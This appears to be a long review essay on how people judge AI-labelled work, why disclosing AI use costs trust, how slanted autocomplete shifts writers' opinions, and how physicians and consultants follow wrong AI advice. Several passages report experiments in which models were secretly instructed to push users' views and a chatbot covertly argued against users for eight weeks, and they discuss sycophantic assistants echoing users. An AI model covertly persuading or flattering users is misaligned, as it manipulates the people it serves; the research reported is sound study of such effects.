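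A single experiment of this kind can easily miss an effect this small. The same team's first paper, *Art-ificial Intelligence* (Raj, Berg and Seamans, 2023), reported no meaningful effect of AI disclosure on ratings of short stories.

De Rooij's (2025) meta-analysis, *Bias Against Artificial Intelligence in Visual Art*, pooled experiments in which people viewed art and read that an AI had made it. The label had a moderate negative effect on judgments of meaning and skill, and a small one on emotional responses such as liking. It also had a small effect on how people perceived basic features such as colour, though only six studies measured this.

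The results varied so much between studies that de Rooij doubts the bias is a fixed feature of how people see art. It was stronger among older people, and Dolan (2026) reports in *Bias against AI art is so deep* that it was stronger online than in laboratories and galleries. Many of the studies also described the AI as an artist working alone, which is not how most artists use it. The effect also varied in a music experiment described in *Human–AI emotional resonance in generative music*. Listeners liked human-sounding classical excerpts less when told that an AI had composed them, but the same label did not consistently make them like electronic music less.

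### A penalty for AI or a bonus for people?

Raj and colleagues always compared an AI label with a human one, so their 6.2% difference could reflect a penalty for the AI label, a bonus for the human label, or both. Haverals and Martin included an unlabelled group, but they always showed the two labels together, so any shift toward one passage was also a shift away from the other.

An experiment on advertising separated the two. Ten professional content creators from a large consulting firm wrote advertisements for products such as an air fryer and messages for campaigns such as eating less junk food. GPT-4 did the same tasks. Other versions were GPT-4 drafts revised by people or human drafts revised by GPT-4. About 1,200 people rated the results. Some were told nothing about who wrote the texts, some were told that both people and AI had been involved but not who wrote what, and some were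 told how each text was made.

People were willing to pay roughly 20% more for a text when they learned that a human expert had written it alone. Their satisfaction also rose, but by only 0.09 points on a seven-point scale. Learning that AI had written or helped to write a text made no significant difference, so the result looks like favouritism toward humans rather than aversion to AI. People preferred GPT-4's texts when they knew nothing about who had written them, and still rated them at least as highly as the experts' texts when they were told who wrote each one.

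This experiment had only about 100 people in each group, so it could have missed a modest penalty for AI. The short-fiction results don't fit a simple bonus either, because the unlabelled story had the lowest average rating, although that may be chance.

Unlabelled work is a problematic neutral baseline because readers who see no author imagine one. Todasco and Cesare's unlabelled group guessed that the story took 75 minutes to write, which was much closer to the estimate for a human than to the one for an AI, so many of them probably assumed that a person had written it. If readers assume a human author by default, a human label changes ratings little, and a preference for human work appears as lower ratings for work labelled as AI. The same preference will appear as higher ratings for work known to be human if readers come to suspect that every text is written by AI.

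People's guesses about who made a work may also depend on how much they like it. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) reports that people shown unlabeled pictures tend to credit the ones they like to humans, whoever made them. Liking a picture might make it seem human-made, or believing a human made it might make people like it more, and the study doesn't show which. Asking people to guess who made a work and rate how much they like it is therefore a poor substitute for assigning labels at random.

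The effect of an AI label also depends on what else people expect to see. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* describes an experiment with human-written profiles of Airbnb hosts. Calling a profile AI-written lowered trust in the host only when participants believed they were looking at a mixture of human and AI profiles, which the researchers named the Replicant Effect. An AI label may therefore have less influence when every item carries it than when only some do.

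### Effort, authenticity and expected quality

One explanation for the penalty is that people treat effort as a sign of quality. In the short-fiction experiment, readers who thought the story had taken longer to write enjoyed it more, even among those who knew an AI had written it (a correlation of 0.37). But enjoying a story may also lead people to guess that it took longer to write. The AI label also cut estimated writing time by 96% but barely changed the ratings. If perceived effort strongly influenced enjoyment, the ratings should have fallen too, unless the label had some offsetting benefit.

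Evidence from social media supports the explanation more strongly. Carney, Riveros and Tully (2025) analysed TikTok data and ran six experiments. They found that AI disclosures reduced engagement because viewers thought the creators had made less effort and felt less connected to them. Signalling greater effort reduced the loss. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because the researchers changed the impression of effort and observed the effect on engagement.

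Raj and colleagues prefer authenticity as an explanation. In their *Online Appendix*, they report that the AI label made writing seem less authentic in every experiment where they asked about this, and that the penalty disappeared once the analysis took authenticity into account. No other measure was so consistent. But "authentic" may be close to a synonym for "written by a person", and readers who dislike a text for any reason may also call it inauthentic. The experiments never varied authenticity separately from the label.

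The simplest explanation is that people expect AI writing to be worse and see what they expect. Several results count against it:

- Articles about AI's impressive emotional or cognitive abilities, which some participants read before the story, did not shrink the penalty.
- In most of the experiments, the supposed human author was only "a participant in a prior study", so readers had little reason to expect great writing from that person.
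- A story supposedly written by a person using AI did as badly as one by AI alone, though a person with a capable tool should write at least as well as the tool.

The last result held even for five stories that had won a writing competition. People wrote all of them between 2018 and 2022, but the experimenters randomly labelled them as the work of a person, an AI or a person using AI. Among 1,572 readers, the AI label lowered the stories' appeal by 0.393 points and the collaboration label lowered it by 0.390.

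However, *Will AI art devalue human creativity?* found that people valued art by humans working with AI more than AI art, though less than human art. Collaboration may have raised ratings here but not in other studies because of the medium or what people compared the work with.

Giving people a cue to a work's meaning may also reduce the bias. In *Where does the bias begin?*, when viewers had only the picture and the label, they rated their liking of paintings at 4.77 with an AI label and 5.17 with a human label. When they had a cue to the work's meaning, the gap shrank from 0.40 points to about 0.12. Viewers may normally assume that an AI picture has no meaning, and look less hard for one.

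Lower ratings do not always lead to different choices. In one of Raj and colleagues' experiments, 864 people could give up a 10-cent bonus to read another piece by the same kind of author, and the AI label made no significant difference to their choice. But MediaCat UK reports on eight studies of online advertisements, some using data from Meta, in which disclosing the use of AI lowered the share of people who clicked by 2.23 percentage points. The effect was stronger for handmade products. People give up nothing by ignoring an advertisement, so even a slight distaste may be enough to stop them from clicking.

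### Messages of comfort

Messages meant to comfort someone are a harder case because the reader judges the author's feelings as well as the words. *AI can help people feel heard* varied both who wrote a reply and who the recipient thought wrote it. AI messages made people feel more heard than human messages did, but believing a message came from AI made them feel less heard. An experiment that varied only the label would have found only the second effect. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* reports that when the labels were true, the two effects cancelled out and people felt equally heard by AI and humans.

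In nine studies reported in *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025), 6,282 people described emotional experiences and received replies all written by an AI. Participants found the replies more empathic and supportive when they thought a person had written them. Zhao (2025), in *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)*, repeated the first study with fewer people and a newer model, and found an effect at least as large (d = 0.47, against 0.34 in the original).

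The size of the gap depended on the kind of empathy the reply expressed. According to Harvard Business School AI Institute's *It Feels Like AI Understands, But Do We Care?*, replies that showed an understanding of the person's feelings scored almost the same under either label. The human label raised scores when the reply claimed to share those feelings or to care about the person.

People also act on this preference. Many chose to wait for a reply from a human rather than get an immediate one from an AI. Some waited even when the person would only read what they had written and not reply, so they evidently weren't waiting for better wording.

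### When is it a mistake to use the label?

A condolence letter matters to the person who receives it partly because a friend sat down to write it. If an AI wrote it, the same words are weaker evidence that the friend was thinking about her, so it is reasonable for her to find the letter less comforting.

An author label is legitimate evidence when the reader can't settle the question from the work alone. Whether a passage contains the letter "e" depends only on the passage, so an AI model makes an error if it excuses a broken rule against using "e" because the passage is labeled as human-written. The text doesn't show whether the writer cares about the reader or has checked the figures in a budget, so the label is relevant to those questions. Rubin and colleagues' results roughly follow this division. A reply can demonstrate understanding by describing a person's situation correctly, but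 it can't demonstrate in the same way that anyone shares the person's grief.

Ratings of creativity are harder to classify because they could refer to the originality of the words, which is the same whoever wrote them, or to how inventive the author was. The fiction experiments mostly let readers choose between these meanings, so a lower creativity rating doesn't by itself prove that a reader made a mistake. Enjoyment is even harder to classify, since a person who enjoys a story less because no human wrote it hasn't got any fact wrong. She is mistaken, though, if she believes the same sentences are clumsier when an AI writes them.

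People can also reason sensibly from a false belief about what the label means. *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) tested headlines with 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. The label made people rate headlines as less accurate and made them less willing to share them, whether the headlines were true or false and whether a person or an AI had written them. Altay and Gilardi attribute this to an assumption that AI did all the work. Under that assumption, a manager who rewrote an AI draft three times would get no more credit than one who copied it without reading it.

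### The cost of admitting it

People may also think less of the manager herself for using AI. Nakano, Takezawa and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship*, collected 990 evaluations from 261 readers across six kinds of communication. Disclosure generally made authors seem less trustworthy, caring, competent and likeable.

Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann found that disclosing AI use reduced trust in all 13 of their experiments, which involved more than 5,000 people, according to the University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*. Their paper, *The transparency dilemma*, covers tasks from communication and analysis to art. In one experiment, described by Glessmer (2025), students had less trust in a teacher who disclosed using AI to grade a test than in one who used a teaching assistant or disclosed nothing.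 People who disclosed AI use were also trusted less than an AI that did the same task on its own.

A low opinion of AI's work doesn't easily explain that last result, since the AI working alone should then have been trusted least. Schilke and Reimann's explanation is legitimacy, meaning whether someone's conduct fits what others expect of the role. A teacher is supposed to read the tests, a duty that a grading program doesn't have. *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* found in a later experiment that disclosure lowered trust by making people's conduct seem less typical, committed and authentic.

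The penalty gives people a reason to hide their use of AI. Schilke and Reimann warn in the University of Arizona's *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* that exposure by someone else appears to cost even more trust than disclosure does. Someone who cared only about keeping others' trust would therefore stay silent when:

chance of exposure × trust lost if exposed < trust lost by disclosing

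As an invented example, suppose the manager would lose 10 points of her colleagues' trust by disclosing that she used AI, and 25 if she were exposed. She can expect to lose less trust by staying silent if the chance of exposure is below 40%. Readers are unlikely to expose her by reading alone if they recognise AI writing as poorly as they recognise AI poetry, where they do little better than guess. So when exposure is rare, even a severe reaction to it may not lead people to disclose.

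Concealing AI use also affects people who don't use AI. Rubin and colleagues found that participants saw a supposedly human reply as less empathic and supportive when they suspected, without any prompting, that AI had helped with it. Zhao's smaller replication found no significant effect of this kind. If the original result holds, each discovery of hidden AI use makes readers a little more suspicious of the next letter, even if a friend wrote it without AI.

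## What changes when the AI's words become the user's own?

The manager's colleagues may rate her plan lower once they know that an AI wrote most of it, but she may come to rate it higher. She asked for the paragraphs, edited them and will have to defend them at a meeting, so she may start to think of them as hers, and people tend to be less critical of their own arguments than of other people's.

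### Going easy on one's own arguments

Trouche, Johansson and colleagues demonstrated this with a trick in *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* (2015). They gave 237 Americans five short logic problems and asked them to choose one of five answers to each and explain why. Straight afterwards, participants saw each problem again with a reminder of their own answer, alongside a different answer and explanation supposedly from someone else, and could change their minds. On one problem, the researchers switched whose answer was whose. Someone who had chosen answer A now read that she had chosen B and that another participant had chosen A. The explanation given for A was the one she had written herself a few minutes earlier.

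When the researchers described the swap at the end, 53% of participants said they had noticed it. Among the rest, 56% had rejected their own explanation. They rejected it more often when it supported a wrong answer (66%) than when it supported the right one (41%), so they had become both harsher and more discerning.

In a second experiment, 174 people gave a quick answer, then wrote an argument for it and could change the answer while writing. On the problem that the researchers later swapped, 13% of those with the right answer dropped it, as did 17% of those with a wrong one, a difference that could easily be chance. Writing an argument evidently did little to expose a mistake. When people later took the same arguments for a stranger's, they rejected 69% of those for wrong answers and 43% of those for right ones.

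Discover's *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* suggests that the participants who missed the trick may just not have been paying attention. Those who spotted it tended to have done well on the problems, and the analysis left them out. This limits the finding to about half the participants, probably the weaker half. But inattention doesn't easily explain why the remaining participants rejected bad arguments more often than good ones.

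In the first experiment, 44 people who missed the swap had originally been right, but then read that they had given a wrong answer. Eighteen of them kept the wrong answer, although the correct argument in front of them was their own. They may have done so partly because they believed the wrong answer was theirs. This result is closer to the manager's situation, because a person who has adopted an assistant's paragraph is also defending something she didn't produce.

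The experiments don't show how much ownership adds in the manager's case. Trouche and colleagues note that people also read other people's arguments superficially when they agree with the conclusion. A sycophantic assistant argues for what she already favours, so she might check its draft lightly whoever she thinks wrote it. An experimenter could separate the two effects by giving people the same AI-written argument, either as part of a text they had edited or as the AI's own work, and counting the errors they found.

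### Who had the idea?

Right after using an assistant, people generally know that the text isn't theirs. *The AI Ghostwriter Effect* (Draxler et al., 2023) reports two studies, with 30 and 96 participants, in which people who used AI-generated text did not consider themselves its owners or authors, yet did not publicly name the AI as the author. Personalising the text did not change this, but people felt more ownership when they had more influence over the text. They gave similar justifications for not naming a human ghostwriter, so some of this behaviour may come from older habits about ghostwriting.

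People also forget over time who contributed what. In *The AI Memory Gap*, Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2025) asked 184 people in the US and UK to suggest solutions to problems such as plastic waste in the oceans. Each participant submitted 40 ideas of a few words, then a sentence about each. A chatbot supplied half of the ideas and half of the sentences, in every combination. When the chatbot supplied the text, participants could only copy it and delete parts, so they couldn't substitute their own.

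About six days later, participants saw their sentences again, mixed with 20 they had never seen. For each one they recognised, they said whether they had come up with the idea alone or with AI support, and answered the same question about the sentence itself. The table shows the share of ideas that people claimed as their own, calculated from the published accuracy estimates.

| Source of the idea | Person wrote the sentence | Chatbot supplied the sentence |
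|---|---|---|
| Person | 92% | 64% |
| Chatbot | 62% | 21% |

People claimed the chatbot's ideas that they had worded themselves about as often as their own ideas that the chatbot had worded. They seem to have relied heavily on the wording to decide whose idea it was. The test encouraged this by showing them the sentences without the original ideas. They did remember something about the ideas themselves, because they claimed their own ideas more often than the chatbot's regardless of who had written the sentence. They also overestimated how well they had done, by 12% for ideas and 6% for sentences.

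The experiment did not include a human partner, and earlier studies that Zindulka and colleagues review found that people also unknowingly claim other people's ideas after brainstorming together. The confusion may have little to do with AI in particular, but an assistant creates more occasions for it because it offers ideas all day and never claims them later.

Suppose the manager's AI assistant suggests keeping the old database running for a month as a fallback, and she writes this into the plan in her own words. A week later, she will probably think it was her idea. If she then asks the assistant about it and it approves, she may believe that two independent judgments agree, when both are the assistant's. Even someone who wants to be honest about using AI may likewise not remember what to declare, especially when a journal or court asks months later.

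### Suggestions that lean one way

An assistant can also suggest words while the user is still working out what she thinks. Autocomplete in an email program or word processor proposes the next few words, and the writer can accept them with a keystroke. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) reports the first large test of whether such suggestions change opinions. The researchers asked 1,506 Americans to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote without suggestions. The rest received suggestions from GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, which the researchers had secretly instructed to argue either that social media is good or that it is bad.

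The researchers wanted the model's suggestions to slant strongly toward one side. In early trials, the suggestions shifted toward the writer's view whenever she argued firmly against that side, so the researchers inserted a second hidden instruction before her latest sentence to restore the slant. Independent judges later classed 86% of the full sentences the model suggested as supporting the intended side.

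People whose assistant favored one side were about twice as likely as the comparison group to argue that side in a given sentence. Some accepted suggestions just to finish sooner, and the effect was largest among the fastest writers. But the posts of people who spent four to six minutes still differed from the comparison group's by 0.20 points on a scale from −1 (bad for society) to 1 (good for society). Participants also wrote 63% of their sentences with no help from the model.

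In a later survey, 45% of those with the favourable assistant said social media is good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote alone (d = 0.22). The critical assistant moved opinion about as far in the other direction (d = 0.19). The effects were small, but few people noticed the slant. Only 10% of those who agreed with the assistant and 30% of those who disagreed found its suggestions unbalanced. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, says in AIhub's *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (2023) that co-writing "doesn't really feel like I'm being persuaded".

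*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by several of the same researchers, covers newer models, more contentious subjects and a way to protect people from the AI's influence. It reports two experiments with 2,582 participants in total. Dolan (2026) describes the designs in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in education. Some wrote alone, some wrote with GPT-3.5 autocomplete suggestions that favoured testing, and some read a list of the AI's arguments before writing without help. On a five-point scale, the autocomplete group ended up nearly half a point closer to the AI's position than those who wrote alone. Reading the list had a weaker effect.

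In the second experiment, the researchers recorded the opinions of 1,097 people weeks in advance so they could measure how much each person's views changed. Participants wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking, and GPT-4's suggestions leaned conservative or liberal depending on the topic. People who received the suggestions again moved toward the AI's position, while people who wrote alone did not. Most of those who received slanted suggestions thought the assistant was reasonable and balanced, and denied that it had influenced them.

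The researchers warned some participants about the bias before they wrote and told others immediately afterwards, but neither approach reduced the shift. They had expected the warning to work because similar warnings help against misinformation. The result also contrasts with the mathematical models of sycophancy, in which a user who knows about the slant can correct for much of it. Those models assume that the AI affects the user only through the evidence it provides, but a writing assistant may also affect what she does.

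### Why would autocomplete change an opinion?

The simplest explanation is that a suggestion may contain an argument the writer hadn't thought of, and a good argument can reasonably change her mind. This is probably part of the answer, since agreeable chatbots made political views more extreme only when they supplied facts. It doesn't easily explain why the list, which presented the AI's arguments without the autocomplete, had a weaker effect. But people may skim a list, and the difference could arise because they pay more attention to a suggestion that appears when they are looking for something to write.

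Jakesch and colleagues give another reason to doubt that content explains everything. The slant was there from the first sentence. If arguments were gradually convincing people, it should have grown as they wrote. This is weak evidence, because accepting a suggestion changes the text at once, whether or not it changes the writer's mind.

Williams-Ceci and colleagues favour self-persuasion as an explanation for part of the effect. In this account, the assistant leads people to write a more one-sided text, and their opinions then shift towards what they wrote. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that this could happen in several ways. People may adjust their stated view to avoid contradicting themselves, or they may infer what they think from what they wrote. Writing for one side may also make its arguments easier to recall during the survey.

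It is hard to tell what role accepting suggestions plays in changing attitudes. In the 2023 experiment, people who accepted more suggestions were influenced more, which fits self-persuasion, but people also accept more from an assistant they already agree with. Dolan reports that in the first of the newer experiments, attitudes shifted even among the roughly 30% who accepted nothing. Williams-Ceci's own wording, that attitudes shifted "even including" those people, is more cautious and might describe only the average for the whole group. If the people who accepted nothing did shift, then adopting the AI's words isn't necessary for influence, although the suggestions could still have steered what they wrote themselves.

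An experiment could test self-persuasion more directly by having one person write with the slanted assistant and another watch a recording of the session. Both would see the same content, but only the first would have written anything. If the writer's opinion shifted more, the difference would have to come from writing.

The last possible explanation is that writers misjudge where an argument came from. A writer who forgets that it came from the AI can't discount it as the AI's, and may judge it as leniently as people judge their own arguments. In the memory experiment, such forgetting was common after a week. However, the autocomplete experiments measured opinions soon after the writing, when participants had had little time to forget. If they had lost track of where the arguments came from, telling them about the bias straight afterwards should also have helped, but it didn't. Misjudged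 origin is therefore a poor explanation for the immediate shift in opinion. It could still make the shift last longer, but nobody has yet followed these participants for weeks or months.

### Eight weeks with a chatbot that argues covertly

All these experiments ensured that participants saw the slanted material. Outside the laboratory, people see it only if the subject comes up. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports a test of influence under those conditions, with 3,160 people who used a chatbot for eight weeks. For one group, the chatbot covertly argued against the user's existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. A second group used an ordinary chatbot, and a third used the ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

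| Kind of influence | Shift in attitude | Equivalent on a yes-or-no question |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of covert argument | 0.034 standard deviations | 1 percentage point |
| One open conversation | 0.36 standard deviations | 21 percentage points |

The open conversation rules out one explanation for the small covert effect, that people's views on this policy were too firm to change. It also fits other research on open persuasion. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found AI more persuasive than champion debaters and professional canvassers across 18,978 conversations. The AI's advantage seemed to come from supplying a lot of information quickly, since coached experts could match an AI limited to human speed and message length. A chatbot that has to stay inconspicuous can't deliver information at that rate.

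Exposure matters as well. In an earlier paper on political persuasion, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, distinguish receiving a message from accepting it. For the average across all users, this means:

average shift = share of users who meet the argument × average shift among those who do

The covert average of 0.034 could therefore be consistent with quite different situations. If the topic came up for everyone, each person moved very little. If it came up for only one user in ten, those users would have moved by 0.34, nearly as far as people in the open conversation. The average matters most to someone worried about elections, while the shift among users who meet the argument is more relevant to someone who often discusses the topic with a chatbot.

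The estimate is also imprecise. If the three groups were about equal in size, the margin of error is probably between 0.06 and 0.09 standard deviations. The true effect could be zero or as high as about 0.1, which is half the effect that a few minutes with a slanted writing assistant produced in 2023.

### How large is subtle influence in ordinary use?

Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot cannot force anyone into an openly persuasive conversation. This argument is strong for chatbots and national politics, since small effects had eight weeks to accumulate and still amounted to very little. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) goes further and argues that the persuasive power AI has in studies has not carried over to the real world at all. But a lack of visible effects is stronger evidence against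 large shifts in opinion than against small ones, because a one-point shift would be hard to spot from outside.

Small shifts could still matter if they all went the same way. In Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, Naaman says that changing an election's outcome might take only 20,000 people in Pennsylvania. About 7 million people vote there in a presidential election, so one percentage point is about 70,000 voters. But nearly all voters would have to use the same slanted assistant, and a changed opinion on one policy seldom changes a vote. The covert chatbot also pushed each person away from their own starting view, so shifts in opposite directions would largely cancel out. Its results can't show what a chatbot would do if it pushed everyone toward one side or flattered people by confirming what they already thought.

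The covert chatbot result is a poor guide to writing assistants because they reach people more often. A person may go for weeks without mentioning economic policy to a chatbot, but autocomplete makes suggestions on whatever she is writing. The manager writes about her database move every day. If her assistant tends to suggest a single switch, she will see that suggestion in emails, meeting notes and the plan itself, and some of the sentences will be partly hers. Her exposure would be close to that of the people in the autocomplete experiments, but repeated for months. It is unknown whether the repetition would strengthen the effect or whether she would settle into a view and stop responding. Her work does have one safeguard that opinions about the death penalty lack, which is that she can check whether the records survived the move.

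## Does professional expertise protect against these effects?

Most participants in the experiments on reliance knew little about the task. Specialists might do better because they should be more likely to spot errors. A database engineer who read the manager's plan, for example, would probably notice that it includes no way to recover lost records. But expertise also tends to make people more confident in their own view, which helps when they are right but can lead them to reject correct advice from the assistant. It also gives a sycophantic assistant a stronger opinion to echo, so an expert may mistake the repetition of her own error for independent agreement.

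### Doctors who received wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, with the usual reference sources and recommendations from GPT-4o. For half the physicians, the recommendations for three of the cases contained deliberate errors. Participants did not have to consult the recommendations, but about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

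Reviewers who did not know which advice each physician had received scored the diagnoses and the reasoning behind them. Physicians averaged 84.9% with error-free advice and 73.3% with flawed advice, a difference of 14.0 points after statistical adjustment (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% with flawed advice. These averages include three cases in which both groups got sound advice. If both groups did equally well on those, the adjusted difference in scores on the other three cases was about 28 points.

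Nobody in the trial worked without AI, so part of the gap between the groups may come from good advice helping one group rather than errors misleading the other. All the physicians had 20 hours of training, so the trial can't show whether it helped, but it clearly did not make them immune to the errors. GPT-4o's retirement matters less here than in most studies because the researchers planted the errors. A newer model would presumably make fewer errors, but that could give physicians less reason to look for them.

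In a follow-up trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 physicians trained in using AI advice from GPT-5.1, which newer models have also replaced. Three of the six recommendations again contained deliberate errors, but this time every physician received them. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation, based on three other kinds of model. They scored 7.6 points higher than the rest (95% range 1.4 to 13.9), so physicians without these cues could have used the advice better. The trial had no group with error-free advice, so it didn't measure whether errors in the newer model's advice lowered scores as much as those in the first trial.

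The problem may not be specific to AI. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which inaccurate advice made diagnoses significantly worse, whether the advice was labeled as coming from an AI or a human.

### Do experts resist wrong advice better than novices?

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that compared radiologists with different amounts of experience. The 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong.

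| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups of radiologists did almost equally well when the suggestions were right. When the suggestions were wrong, the most experienced radiologists were more than twice as likely as the least experienced to give the correct rating, but even they got more than half of these mammograms wrong. The suggestions were simulated and gave only a category, without an explanation, so the figures may not apply to a language model that explains its answers.

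Experience may help people tell good advice from bad, rather than make them warier of all advice. *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support* tested how well physicians and medical students diagnosed ear infections with advice from a fictitious AI that was right 86% of the time. The students were the most likely to follow the AI when it was wrong, and the least experienced physicians were the next most likely. The students were also the most likely to stick with a wrong diagnosis when the AI was right.

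Across studies, the advantage of experts is less clear. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a review, found nine studies in which AI improved the performance of experts and non-experts about equally, six in which non-experts gained more and two in which experts did. An earlier version of the review included eleven studies of whether clinicians followed the advice. Experts followed it less often than novices in four, and the other seven found no clear relationship with expertise. These counts are a crude guide because a small study can easily miss a real difference. Following advice less often is also not an advantage in itself if the advice is usually right.

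When novices gain more from an AI than experts do, it may simply be because experts have less to learn from it. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, lists of possible diagnoses from language models helped less experienced physicians but not specialists. Biased lists greatly reduced the benefit. This pattern doesn't show that the specialists were better at rejecting bad suggestions.

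### When a doctor reads the sources

Experts who can't judge an answer from their own knowledge should still be able to judge the evidence cited for it. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested this with 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries. Twenty of the physicians had at least ten years of experience after residency. Each physician answered 16 questions alone, then saw the answers and cited sources given by an assistant built on Llama-4 Scout, an older open-weight model. They rated whether each source supported the assistant's answer, then gave their own final answer.

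With the assistant, the physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, and only one physician did worse. But their judgments of the sources strongly predicted whether they changed their minds, both correctly and incorrectly.

| Starting point | What the physician did | A source seemed to support the AI | No source seemed to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, AI right | Adopted the AI's answer | 76.9% | 34.0% |
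| Physician right, AI wrong | Kept their own answer | 34.8% | 92.0% |

The second row covers only 48 decisions, so its percentages are rough. The physicians' opinions of the sources were also not randomly assigned. A physician who already believed the AI's wrong answer may have read its sources more generously, and misleading sources may have been more common for difficult questions. Still, these physicians had to evaluate each source, whereas most lay participants in Kim and colleagues' experiment never opened one. Even experts who check the evidence can accept a wrong answer if the evidence appears to support it.

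### Confidence cuts both ways

Experts can also perform worse by trusting their own judgment too much. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo et al., 2024) found that access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning compared with conventional resources. Yet GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians who had only those resources. The physicians with access to GPT-4 may have dismissed good suggestions or not known how to get them.

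This result is no longer typical. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a later trial in which GPT-4 improved physicians' decisions about managing patients, though they took longer. A 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues found that AI improved diagnosis whether it gave the first opinion or the second. But physicians working with the AI did not clearly outperform the AI alone, so their expertise added less than one might hope.

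In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, examiners looked for signs of disease in Barrett's oesophagus, a condition that can lead to cancer. They disregarded a correct AI suggestion and made a wrong diagnosis in 16% of cases. Experts were more likely than non-experts to abandon a correct diagnosis even though the AI agreed with it (p = 0.042). Overconfidence doesn't easily explain this, since an overconfident expert should have kept the original diagnosis. The difference may be due to chance, because the p-value is close to the usual 0.05 threshold for significance.

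An AI can also raise clinicians' confidence without making it a better guide to their accuracy. *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* reports that clinicians were right 62.5% of the time when an AI suggested the correct diagnosis and 40.0% when it suggested a wrong one. They were somewhat more confident with the AI than without it (p = 0.058), but their confidence did not depend on whether the AI was right.

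Knowing about AI, a different kind of expertise, may not help with this problem. *Why expertise won't protect you from AI's influence* (Requarth, 2026) describes a study in which people used ChatGPT to answer questions from a US law school admission test. Those who knew more about AI were more confident in their performance but judged it less accurately.

Requarth also mentions an older experiment, which didn't involve AI, in which estate agents valued houses after seeing manipulated asking prices. The prices influenced the agents as much as they influenced students. The students admitted this, but the agents largely denied it and credited their professional judgment. Experts may therefore be no more reliable than anyone else when they say an assistant doesn't sway them.

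### Can doctors learn that an AI is wrong?

Professionals often see how their decisions turn out, which should help them recognize a bad adviser. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, asked 105 physicians to decide whether to give a new drug to each of 60 fictitious patients with a made-up disease. An AI had supposedly classified half the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as barely sensitive. The classification was meaningless, because 70% of treated patients and 20% of untreated patients recovered in both groups. The physicians learned each patient's outcome immediately after their decision.

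They gave the drug to 89% of the patients labelled highly sensitive and 56% of the others. They then rated its effectiveness at 69.5 out of 100 for the first group and 51 for the second. The correct answer for both groups was 50, the difference between the recovery rates with and without the drug.

The error was probably hard for the physicians to see because each left only about three of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients untreated, too few to learn how many would have recovered anyway. In a second experiment the drug had no effect, and physicians did not notice that either.

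Vinas and colleagues had found the same pattern among ordinary internet users, but they did not test the two groups side by side. The disease was also invented, so the physicians' medical knowledge was irrelevant. The experiment shows that medical training doesn't automatically make people better at testing an AI's claims. A physician might still catch a similar error about a disease she knows well.

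### A consulting task chosen to defeat GPT-4

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2023 experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. About half worked on tasks such as inventing and marketing a new shoe, where GPT-4 improved the quality of their work by roughly 30%. The other 373 had to recommend which of a company's brands had the most growth potential. The spreadsheet they received looked complete, but notes from interviews with company insiders contained details that changed the answer. The researchers designed this task so that GPT-4 would get it wrong without careful guidance.

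| Group | Correct recommendation | Average time | Coherence of the argument (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 84.5% | 38 minutes | 5.9 |
| GPT-4 | 70.6% | 31 minutes | 6.9 |
| GPT-4 and an overview of how to prompt it | 60.0% | 26 minutes | 7.3 |

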